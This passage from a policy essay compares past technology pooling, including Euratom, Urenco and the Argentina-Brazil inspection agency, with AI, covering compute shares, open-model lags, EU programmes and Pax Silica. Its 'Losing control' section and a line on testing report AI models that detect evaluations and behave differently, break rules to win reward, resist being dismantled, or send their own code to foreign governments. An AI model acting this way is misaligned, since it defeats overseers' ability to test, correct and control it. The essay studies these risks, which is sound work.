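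West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the treaty, but successive French governments delayed. On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to postpone ratification indefinitely. Italy then stopped its own ratification.

The treaty had several kinds of opponents in France. Followers of Charles de Gaulle objected to the loss of sovereignty, and Communists to an army aligned with the United States against the Soviet Union. Other deputies feared German soldiers in any uniform, or did not want to be left alone with Germany in an army that Britain refused to join. Pleven's 1950 plan had mixed nationalities at the level of the battalion, which has several hundred men, but the treaty did so only at the level of the division, which has many thousands. The German contingents would therefore have looked much more like a German army.

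Fear of the Soviet Union had faded as well. Stalin died in March 1953, and the fighting in Korea ended that July. This fits the view that a common enemy drove European integration. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet army was still in East Germany and the same six states agreed to create the common market in 1957. France also had an alternative, while in 1950 it had no comparable one for the Ruhr. West Germany joined NATO in 1955, so France got the German army it had tried to avoid, but with American and British troops on German soil to make it tolerable.

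### Euratom and the French bomb

The six next tried to pool civil nuclear energy. They signed the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* in Rome on 25 March 1957 (CVCE). They hoped the new community, Euratom, would give them a common nuclear industry and reduce their dependence on imported oil.

On paper, Euratom had stronger rights over nuclear materials than the High Authority had over coal. It formally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in members' civil plants, though whoever lawfully held the material could use it. Its Supply Agency alone could sign contracts for these materials, so that no member could corner the supply. Its inspectors could enter civil plants to check that nobody was diverting material from its declared use.

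The inspections were Euratom's main achievement. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory, and its neighbours could check its civil industry under rules that also applied to theirs. The inspectors still work across the European Union. The supply rules mattered less than their wording suggests, because uranium became plentiful and users came to negotiate most contracts themselves, which the Agency then approved.

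Euratom could not stop the French bomb, because the treaty exempted material meant for defence. Inspectors checked whether a plant did what its operator had declared, so a government that declared a military purpose broke no rule. France had begun preparing for a bomb before the treaty and would not have signed one that ruled it out. France tested a bomb in February 1960, two years after Euratom began work.

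Euratom did not create a common nuclear industry either. France had the largest nuclear programme of the six and favoured its own type of reactor, while West German companies preferred American designs. Each government wanted to place orders with its own firms. The six considered building a uranium enrichment plant together, but the United States offered enriched uranium cheaply, and France built its own plant, which could supply its weapons. Cheap oil made nuclear power much less urgent. Euratom ran joint research centres, but members would not give it the projects they cared about most.

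### Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had more success with a single product. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, under which they combined their work on the gas centrifuge and set up what became the company Urenco. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, which leaves the gas near the centre richer in the lighter uranium that reactors need. The same machines can enrich uranium further until it is suitable for a bomb, so the three governments were sharing a technology with military value.

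Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany each had their own centrifuge research, and none wanted to pay alone for an industry that would have to compete with the United States. A joint committee of the three governments supervised exports and secrecy, while their shared company, Urenco, dealt with customers. Their 1970 treaty kept the joint plants out of weapons work. Sharing the business with two neighbours also made it easier for West Germany to enrich uranium without alarming other countries. Urenco is now one of the world's largest suppliers of enriched uranium.

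The joint project did not keep its secrets, however. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The partners had no reason to fear each other, but their project still helped other countries towards the bomb. Supervision by three governments did not prevent the theft, but a single national company could have had the same leak, so this is not proof against pooling.

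Urenco succeeded where Euratom's enrichment plans had failed, partly because it had paying customers and only three members instead of six. France, the founding Euratom member most determined to have its own military programme, was not part of the original Urenco agreement.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are the only clear rivals among the successful cases. Both had military governments for much of the 1970s and early 1980s, and each built uranium enrichment plants closed to outside inspectors. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair. Neither had a nuclear weapon, but each had reason to wonder whether the other was working on one.

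Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved before the inspections began. In 1979 they settled a dispute with Paraguay over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 they signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. After civilian presidents took office, they visited each other's sensitive nuclear plants in 1987 and 1988. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency joined the arrangement through a four-party agreement that December. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

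The two countries pooled their inspectors but kept their nuclear industries separate. Brazil's navy is still developing a reactor for a submarine. Most of this fits the definition of cooperation rather than integration, although the agency is a common institution with its own staff.

Several things made the agreement easier than the one Baruch wanted. Neither country had to give up an arsenal, and neither had such a large lead that a freeze would have locked in its advantage. By 1991 neither government seriously expected an attack, so inspectors were unlikely to guide one. Both also wanted better relations with foreign technology suppliers, and mutual inspection let them offer reassurance without first accepting a treaty they disliked. The order of events suggests that the agency preserved trust that diplomacy and civilian rule had already begun to create. The case is therefore weak evidence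 for Djeffal's claim that a joint authority produces trust, but better evidence that rivals can agree to inspect each other once they have some trust.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Rivalry between partners | Military value | Commercial gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Strong and growing | Decisive | Uncertain and distant | Never adopted |
| European Defence Community, 1952 | Recent enemies, now aligned | Very high | Small | French Assembly shelved it |
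| Euratom, 1957 | Low | High, but defence uses exempt | Large hopes, slow returns | Inspections lasted; national programmes continued |
| Urenco, 1970 | Low | High if misused | Large | Lasting joint company, with a serious leak |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | Moderate and fading | High if misused | Small | Lasting mutual inspection, no common industry |

No state in these cases handed over a weapon it already had or was determined to get. The arrangements that lasted either exempted weapons, as Euratom did, or joined states that were willing to do without them. Britain is a partial exception, since it had a bomb when it joined Urenco, but it kept its arsenal outside the company. Profit helped to hold Urenco together. Argentina and Brazil needed much less of that incentive, probably because letting in inspectors is a smaller concession than sharing an industry.

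Five cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. The Baruch Plan combined the fiercest rivalry with the greatest military value and the least certain profit, so any of the three could explain its failure. The cases are also not independent, since West Germany took part in three of them, each time under American protection. All five are well known and were chosen because they seemed relevant, so they may not resemble the many joint projects that governments discussed and quietly dropped.

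The European Defence Community is the best evidence that military value alone can prevent pooling, because its members were allies. But the 1954 motion to postpone the treaty would have failed if 28 French deputies had changed their votes. If France and Italy had then ratified it, the table would list six countries that merged most of their armies two years after signing, and the obvious conclusion would be that allies can pool almost anything.

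The table also has no case in which active rivals could expect large, immediate profits from sharing a technology. Goldstein and Salib's joint American and Chinese laboratory would be such a case, so the failure of the Baruch Plan is evidence against the laboratory but does not prove that it couldn't work.

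## Is AI more like steel or more like warheads

When governments pooled technology, they shared what civilian industry needed and kept back what was meant for war. AI is harder to divide this way because the same model may write software for a bank or look for weak points in an army's network. Chips, data and finished models also differ greatly, and people who disagree about which historical analogy fits AI are often thinking of different parts of it.

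| Property | Coal and steel | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | Most industries | None for the weapon itself, though reactors use similar materials | Most industries |
| Physical inputs | Mines and mills that cannot move | Uranium and a few enrichment plants | Chips and electricity; users can be in another country |
| Copying | Every ton has to be made | A stolen design still needs material and a factory | A model is a file, but running it takes chips |
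| Counting and checking | Tons, prices and company books | Launchers from space, warheads only with inspectors | Chips roughly, capability poorly |
| Ownership | Private and state companies | States | Mostly private companies |
| Concentration | Many companies in six countries | Nine states | One main chipmaker; about 72 percent of compute in the United States |
| Speed of change | Steel output up 43 percent in five years | Years to design and deploy a weapon | World compute more than triples in a year |
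| Decisive lead | No | Hardly; the American monopoly lasted four years | Disputed |

AI resembles steel in its uses and ownership, but it is closer to nuclear technology in how few places can make the essential input. Neither history is much help in understanding a product that people can copy for almost nothing and is out of date within a year.

### Uses and owners

AI's civilian uses are a reason to favour pooling over arms control. As Goldstein and Salib argue, a state that gave up frontier AI would lose the civilian benefits too, and a cap on steel in the 1950s would have hurt every builder and carmaker in Western Europe. But civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than they were in steel. A mill has to change its equipment to switch from rails to gun barrels, which an inspector can see, while a model needs only a different instruction. The political scientist James Fearon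 expects this problem to be worst in biology. In his essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that wide scientific access to such AI probably has enormous benefits and that forbidden work would be very hard to monitor.

A common authority can regulate privately owned companies, as the High Authority did with mines and mills, but the size of the companies that own AI compute would make this harder. The High Authority could not get even ordinary steelmakers to charge the prices they published. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, puts the combined share of all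 Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, less than that of any one of the leading American owners.

Companies can also race without any government telling them to. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, points out that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy under which it might relax its safeguards if a competitor did.

### Where the chips are

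Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. These figures are based on a May 2025 count by Epoch AI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, though its compilers thought the shares were broadly right.

Newer estimates use customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the parts of a chip, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but they are weaker. The American share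 of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, so the gap is widening. Europe is unlikely to catch up soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that it will have about 5 percent of the world's compute in 2031.

The Chinese figures are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the verified Chinese systems as a lower bound because so little information is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of compute. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. Some smuggled chips may have passed through Malaysia, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

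Even a perfect count of the chips in each country would not show who was using them. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that AI chips differ from missiles because people can use them remotely. A company in Shanghai, for example, can use a chip in Malaysia. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that American officials are increasingly interested in technology that verifies a chip's location. This would help against smuggling, but inspectors would need records from the companies that rent out chips to find out who was renting them.

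Chip production is easier to control. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Epoch AI reports that TSMC also does the advanced packaging. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Brundage thinks governments could track compute even if China built a separate supply chain, as long as advanced factories stay so expensive that nobody can hide one.

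Uranium is probably the better comparison, since coal and steel came from hundreds of sites. But the six members of the coal and steel community had the advantage of pooling resources from their own territory, whereas the United States and China would be sharing the output of a company based in Taiwan, whose status is one of the main things they might fight over.

### Data and coal

Djeffal's comparison of data with coal does not hold for sharing, because coal was scarce and furnaces used it up, while any number of countries can train on the same data. Abecassis and colleagues note that most of the data needed for frontier AI is already public on the internet. The expensive part is paying experts to label examples and write model answers, and companies usually keep the results private. Sharing that cost would save money but would not create the dependence that Schuman wanted, because a member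 that left a data pool could take a copy of everything with it. Some data, such as health or military records, is scarce because governments guard it, and their reasons for guarding it would also make them slow to share it.

Chips are scarce, as coal was. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding limit on how fast companies can expand their compute, since new factories take years to build. Electricity is even more like coal, because data centres use it up. In a steelworks analogy, electricity is the coal, chips are the furnaces, and data is more like knowledge of metallurgy, which one mill can acquire without another losing it.

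A common authority could therefore hold chips, data centres and electricity contracts. It could ration computing time in a shortage, as the Treaty of Paris provided for coal. It could also charge a levy on compute and inspect the records of companies that rent out chips. A shared library of labelled data would be useful but would give the authority little leverage over its members. The authority could keep a model in a secure building, but it would lose exclusive control once somebody copied the model, and it could not control the ideas behind it at all.

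Any compute the authority held would also lose its importance quickly. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. A pool that had 10 percent of the world's compute and bought nothing more would have about 3 percent after a year and less than 1 percent after two. In the 1950s, a steelmaker in the Community that did not expand for a year would have lost about 7 percent of its market share. The growth may be slowing a little, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the capacity of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. Governments negotiated the Treaty of Paris quickly, in under a year, but the world's stock of AI compute would more than double in that time.

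The members' contributions would also be very unequal. France and Germany each had a great deal of coal or steel to contribute. If the United States and China pooled all their compute at current shares, 88 percent of it would be American. The US government would probably ask what it was getting in return.

### Copying and the gap between models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. The best models are closed, so customers use them over the internet without receiving the weights. The time an open model takes to match the best closed one is a rough measure of how long a lead in AI lasts.

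*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well on a general index. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when it came out a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, including the top four in Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*.

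Other methods give different estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the delay at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. The larger figure may be more accurate, since developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

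These delays fit fairly well with Amodei's estimate in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) mentions that estimate alongside a strong new model that Moonshot released ten weeks later, but Barry's figure, from the autumn, is still within Amodei's range.

Theft could close the gap faster. After Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco's Dutch subcontractor, Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges and find the uranium. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and need only chips to run it. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading companies are years away from reliably keeping out skilled government hackers. He concludes that other states will never be far behind the United States by default, and that their main limit will be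 the compute they have for adapting and running models.

A lead in models may therefore last months, while a lead in compute lasts much longer. If the United States and China had the same model, the United States could run roughly seven copies for each Chinese one. Sharing a model is therefore less likely to make two rivals equal, which is why Goldstein and Salib wanted their joint laboratory to divide the computing power too.

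Verification is similarly split, since an inspector can count chips much more easily than learn what they are doing, just as satellites could count silos but not warheads. Chip counts are also an incomplete guide to ability. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute grew 2.6-fold, mainly because older measures of compute leave out memory and the links between chips. Testing the models themselves is difficult too, because Rendall and colleagues report that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. American analysts badly misjudged the missile gap even though missiles were easier to count and did not change their behavior when inspected.

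### Can a lead be decisive?

The case for a decisive lead rests on AI that improves AI. Rendall and colleagues explain that such AI could produce better software, better chips and more chip factories, with progress in each speeding up the others. They think using AI coding agents to build AI is arguably an early stage of this. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that if nobody agrees to slow down, a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen in a decade. In a 2023 survey, more than half of the experts gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The idea now shapes policy. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* placed it at the heart of Washington's debate on technology controls.

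If a century of progress took only a decade, a three-month lead would be worth about two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lead about six years. The American-led coalition in the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main example, was 20 to 30 years ahead. The present gap would have to grow several times over to match that. It might if the leader's AI began improving itself well before the rival's, but that would depend on how steeply the improvement accelerated, which nobody has observed yet.

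Fearon grants for the sake of argument that superintelligence may arrive and asks what it could do against nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its bombs protect it from invasion. An AI-driven boom would make a country richer without making a nuclear-armed enemy easier to conquer. To change that, the country leading in AI would have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons in one strike or stop nearly every weapon launched in retaliation.

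Aschenbrenner thinks the strike is possible. In his version, as LawAI describes it, sensors find the weapons and billions of tiny drones disable them. LawAI is unsure whether this would work. Fearon objects mainly to the strike's complexity. The attacker would have to find submarines, truck-mounted launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and hit them all at about the same time. If this took 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9 percent of the time, they would all work only 37 percent of the time. An attacker could add spare drones and backup plans but could never rehearse the whole operation, so even a superintelligence could not know its real chances of success.

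The defender can also make the task harder. It can build decoys and move launchers by coin toss, which no AI, however intelligent, could predict without more information. If the oceans became transparent, it could put submarines in Lake Baikal or Lake Superior. It could isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks. Against a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon admits that some of these steps would themselves be dangerous, and that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysts also argue that deterrence will probably survive.

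Slow adoption supports Fearon's argument. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, expects armies and economies to take more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrives. But delay also affects the defender, which needs shipyards and tunnels for its countermeasures, and a leading state with better AI might build faster. Fearon's argument is strongest for forces that can already hide, such as submarines at sea, and weaker for any protection that a state would have to start building after it fell behind.

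Fearon's argument also covers fewer countries and fewer kinds of defeat than it may seem to. It doesn't apply to Germany, Japan or Brazil, which have no nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from such states. It also doesn't address a rival that becomes unimportant without being attacked. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, and it counts China merely ceasing to be a great power as disempowerment. That could happen through trade and technology. Much of the dispute comes from this difference between being conquered and losing great-power status. Fearon gives good reasons to doubt that a lead would let one nuclear power conquer another, but a government may race to avoid a much smaller loss.

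Given the current gap in AI between the United States and China, a decisive military lead for either looks unlikely, and espionage makes it even less likely. Leaders may still believe in such a lead, and Mueller argues that their expectations affect the risk of war more than the actual state of the technology does. This is a reason not to exaggerate the value of a lead.

### Losing control

Unlike steel or warheads, advanced AI might try to prevent its owners from dismantling it. If it did, its builder would be in as much danger as its rival. Steel posed no such risk to the states that produced it in 1950. Nuclear weapons did endanger their owners, since a faulty sensor could have started a war that neither side wanted, but a warhead does not resist being dismantled.

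Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen without anyone intending it. Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they cannot see why it behaves that way. Many different goals produce the same good behaviour in training, so the model may act differently once it is in use. It could harm people without hating them, just as engineers who flood a valley for a dam kill the ants there. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. It is a large step from there to a system that escapes human control altogether. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a grave danger or that it poses none.

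Fearon writes that he has no considered view on AI with its own aims. His countermeasures could protect China from an American system under Washington's control, but it is not obvious how deterrence would work against a system that obeyed nobody. Such a system might even exploit the rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI sends its own code to foreign governments and promises to help them dominate the world.

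The risk of losing control of AI gives rivals an interest in each other's competence that France and Germany never had over steel. Brundage argues that neither Washington nor Beijing would gain anything if the other's AI escaped all human control. A joint body for AI could therefore have a purpose even if its members expected to stay enemies. If it held the chips, it could halt a training run that looked dangerous. It could not recall a model that had already spread to computers outside its reach, so its inspectors would have to recognise the danger before the model spread.

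## What Europe and the US-led bloc have pooled since 2018

In the eight years after the Brussels declaration, European governments bought supercomputers together, passed a common AI law and announced a joint research laboratory. Only the law gave a common body authority over companies in the member states. Otherwise, governments shared money or machines, or only told each other their plans. Many European governments have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the AI supply chain, which has grown quickly but commits its members to very little.

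### Shared supercomputers

The declaration led first to a Coordinated Plan on AI, which the Commission published in December 2018. Governments were to write national strategies and, together with companies, raise investment to at least €20 billion a year. Nobody could penalise a country that ignored the plan. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, found that the Commission and the governments had not coordinated their measures effectively.

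EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing programme, went further because its members buy machines together. It owes little to the declaration, since the Commission had proposed it three months earlier. Its members are the EU, more than thirty states (including some outside the EU, such as Norway) and a few industry associations. The EU has half the votes on the governing board and the participating states have the other half, so neither the Commission nor the governments can decide alone. When the board votes on buying a machine, each state's share of the states' half depends on how much it is paying.

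The newest large shared machine is LUMI-AI, a supercomputer in Finland. *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* (Helenius, 2026) announced the €387.8 million contract. EuroHPC and six countries are paying for it, according to *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Running costs and other expenses bring the total to more than €612 million. Norway is paying 220 million kroner for a little over 3 percent of the machine, according to Digi.no's *Norge betaler 220 millioner for tre prosent av finsk superdatamaskin*. That share will give Norwegian users more computing power than Olivia, the country's strongest supercomputer.

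Norway gets computing time on the machine roughly in proportion to what it pays. It has no say over Finland's other computers, and if it left, it would lose that time but keep its own data centres. This is a sensible way to buy something expensive, but it differs from the Coal and Steel Community, whose High Authority regulated mines and mills it had not paid for.

EuroHPC has also grown from a programme mainly for scientific computing into one that supports "AI Factories", hubs that use its supercomputers to develop generative AI (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories*). Nineteen are planned, and *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor 2026) puts total European investment in supercomputing and AI Factories at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. In February 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the AI Factories "the largest public investment in AI in the world" (Science|Business).

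This expansion is probably the best recent evidence for spillover, since cooperation on one kind of computing led to cooperation on another. But governments extended an institution they already had, much as they reused parts of the Treaty of Paris in 1957. The success of American chatbots after 2022 gave them a strong reason to do so, and they might have built something similar without EuroHPC.

### The AI Act

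The AI Act of 2024 moved more authority to a common body than any of the computing projects did. EU governments adopt such laws together with the European Parliament, and only a qualified majority of governments has to agree, normally 55 percent of the states representing 65 percent of the population. The law then binds even governments that voted against it. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted voluntary codes instead of binding rules for general-purpose models, but they eventually accepted binding rules.

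National regulators enforce the Act for most uses of AI, but the Commission enforces it for general-purpose models, including frontier models, through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, test the model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The High Authority could inspect companies' records and fine them up to 1 percent of turnover. On paper, the Commission has at least as much power over the developer of a frontier model as the High Authority had over a steelmaker.

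The AI Act differs from the High Authority mainly in whose companies it covers. The High Authority let France see what the Ruhr's coal and steel producers were doing, while the Act's rules for frontier models apply mostly to American companies that sell in Europe. France may find these rules useful, but not for learning what Germany is building.

The Act also exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, much as Euratom exempted defence material. The Act mainly regulates the sale and use of AI. The Commission cannot use it to share out scarce chips or charge a levy on computing power, whereas the six governments gave the High Authority such powers over coal production.

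### Gigafactories and promised money

The announced sums became much larger in February 2025, when von der Leyen presented InvestAI, a €200 billion partnership, at an AI summit in Paris. Belga's *200bn euro alliance seeks to put Europe in driving seat* breaks this down into €50 billion from the EU and €150 billion from companies. The private share depends on the EU AI Champions Initiative. According to Communications of the ACM, the American venture capital firm General Catalyst leads this group, and a spokeswoman would say only that investors "stand ready to activate" the money, which is a much weaker commitment than a budget.

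In April 2025 the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan proposed up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU passed a regulation on public support for them early in 2026, and in July it invited bids for up to seven. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) valued the programme at €30 billion, of which only about €1 billion was committed. The Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, 2026), so the committed money would pay for at most a quarter of one.

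The rest has to come mainly from companies. The call for bids describes a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", and Open Future presents the public money as guaranteed demand for what the companies build, so governments help create data centres in Europe without owning most of them. A company that runs a gigafactory will want paying customers, which might as easily be a car maker or an American AI developer as a European research group.

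Governments have pooled less money for research. The European Commission (2025) promised a European AI Research Council, the body that von der Leyen had compared to CERN. The closest equivalent so far is RAISE, a "virtual" institute with €107 million from the EU's research programme. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes it as a distributed network. Djeffal wanted something similar in 2018, whereas people who want to train large models have asked for a central laboratory.

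### The laboratory announced in Paris

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), announced on 2 December 2026, is closer to a central laboratory. Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission. According to the Élysée, they will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years to a non-profit laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

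France, Germany and the Commission had earlier planned a "European Frontier AI Initiative", which the Centre for Future Generations expected to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project under a new name, it has more members but is about a year behind schedule, and the world's AI computing power has roughly tripled in that time.

EFAI's computing capacity is less certain. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated news summary, gives a figure of 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. The Centre for Future Generations had proposed 200,000 "superchips", each containing two processors, for its European laboratory. EFAI would have about 3 percent as many processors.

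That is too little to compete with the largest American training runs, but EFAI may not need to. According to Le Fil IA, the laboratory will work openly and study new designs for AI, such as models of the physical world. This kind of research depends more on many medium-sized experiments than on one enormous one. Working openly would make EFAI a weak test of the coal and steel argument, because outsiders could get most of what the members get by reading the published results.

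| Step | What members share | Money | Power over members' own companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Plan, 2018 | Targets and national strategies | No common fund | None |
| EuroHPC, since 2018 | Supercomputers | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including AI Factories | None |
| AI Act, 2024 | Rules for products and models | Mainly the cost of enforcement | Yes, outside defence and national security |
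| Gigafactories, planned in 2025 | Support for largely private data centres | €30 billion sought, about €1 billion committed | None |
| EFAI, 2026 | Computing time and a laboratory | More than €1 billion at first | None outside the laboratory |

American companies spend far more. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, mostly in its cloud computing business. At that rate it would spend EFAI's initial funding in about two days, and the €30 billion for seven gigafactories in about two months. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Amazon also builds warehouses and expects to earn the money back from customers, but even a much larger European budget would not close the gap.

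### Dependence on American suppliers

Europeans cannot count on always being able to buy the AI they need, which makes catching up more important. A US decision showed this in June 2026, when it cut foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. Customers of a closed model have no copy of it, so they can lose it at once. A French steelmaker whose German coal stopped arriving in 1952 would at least have had a stockpile to use while it looked for another supplier.

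A European laboratory that trained its own models would be protected against a decision of that kind, but much less protected against a ban on chips. LUMI-AI will use processors from the American company AMD, and Stan points out that the chips in the gigafactories will be American too. If the US government refused to allow sales of the next generation, existing European machines would keep working but fall behind quickly.

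Abecassis and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their plan for bridge powers. Buying together may get EuroHPC's members a better price, but the supplier's government keeps a veto. But the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories need, so cutting Europe off would also carry some risk for the United States.

### What Pax Silica is

The EU dealt with this dependence partly by joining its main supplier in Pax Silica (roughly, "silicon peace") in June 2026. The US State Department had launched the initiative the previous December. The first seven signatories were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips in question, attended the launch only as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

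Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined Pax Silica early in 2026. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reported that the EU, Germany and Greece joined in June, and by the end of July the alliance had 26 states and the EU. At a June summit in Washington, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

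Pax Silica's members want to depend less on any single supplier, above all China, for what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. In a statement carried by The Tribune, the State Department calls the initiative a "positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others". Members are supposed to map supply chains, invest together and protect sensitive technology. The Finnish government expected its participation to bring more investment, innovation and cooperation between companies, as Valtioneuvosto's *Suomi osallistuu tekoälyä ja luotettavia teknologiatoimitusketjuja käsittelevään Pax Silica-huippukokoukseen* (2026) explains.

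Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts Pax Silica with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan to license and cap exports of AI chips to most of the world, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. Pax Silica instead offers trusted partners access to American technology, and the Carnegie analysis, from March 2026, found no licensing requirements attached to it. This is a better offer for a country such as India, but Washington can withdraw access it grants as a favour more easily than access under a treaty.

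Pax Silica has little money so far. In March the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million for the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times, a small American news site, could not establish from public records that the government had spent any of it (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). A second project, the "Silicon Highway", would use AI and cryptography to check cargo, beginning in Panama. The department offered up to $50 million for it, but the public listing showed total funding of zero.

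The largest planned site is an industrial hub in the Philippines that would cover about 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that more than 70 organisations have joined a network against Pax Silica, partly because the hub might use up to 90 million litres of water a day. The head of the Philippine agency developing the site said in May that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity. If the Philippine account is right, the United States wanted another member to accept American law on the site, whereas the members of the Coal and Steel Community all accepted the same common rules.

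### The San Francisco Declaration

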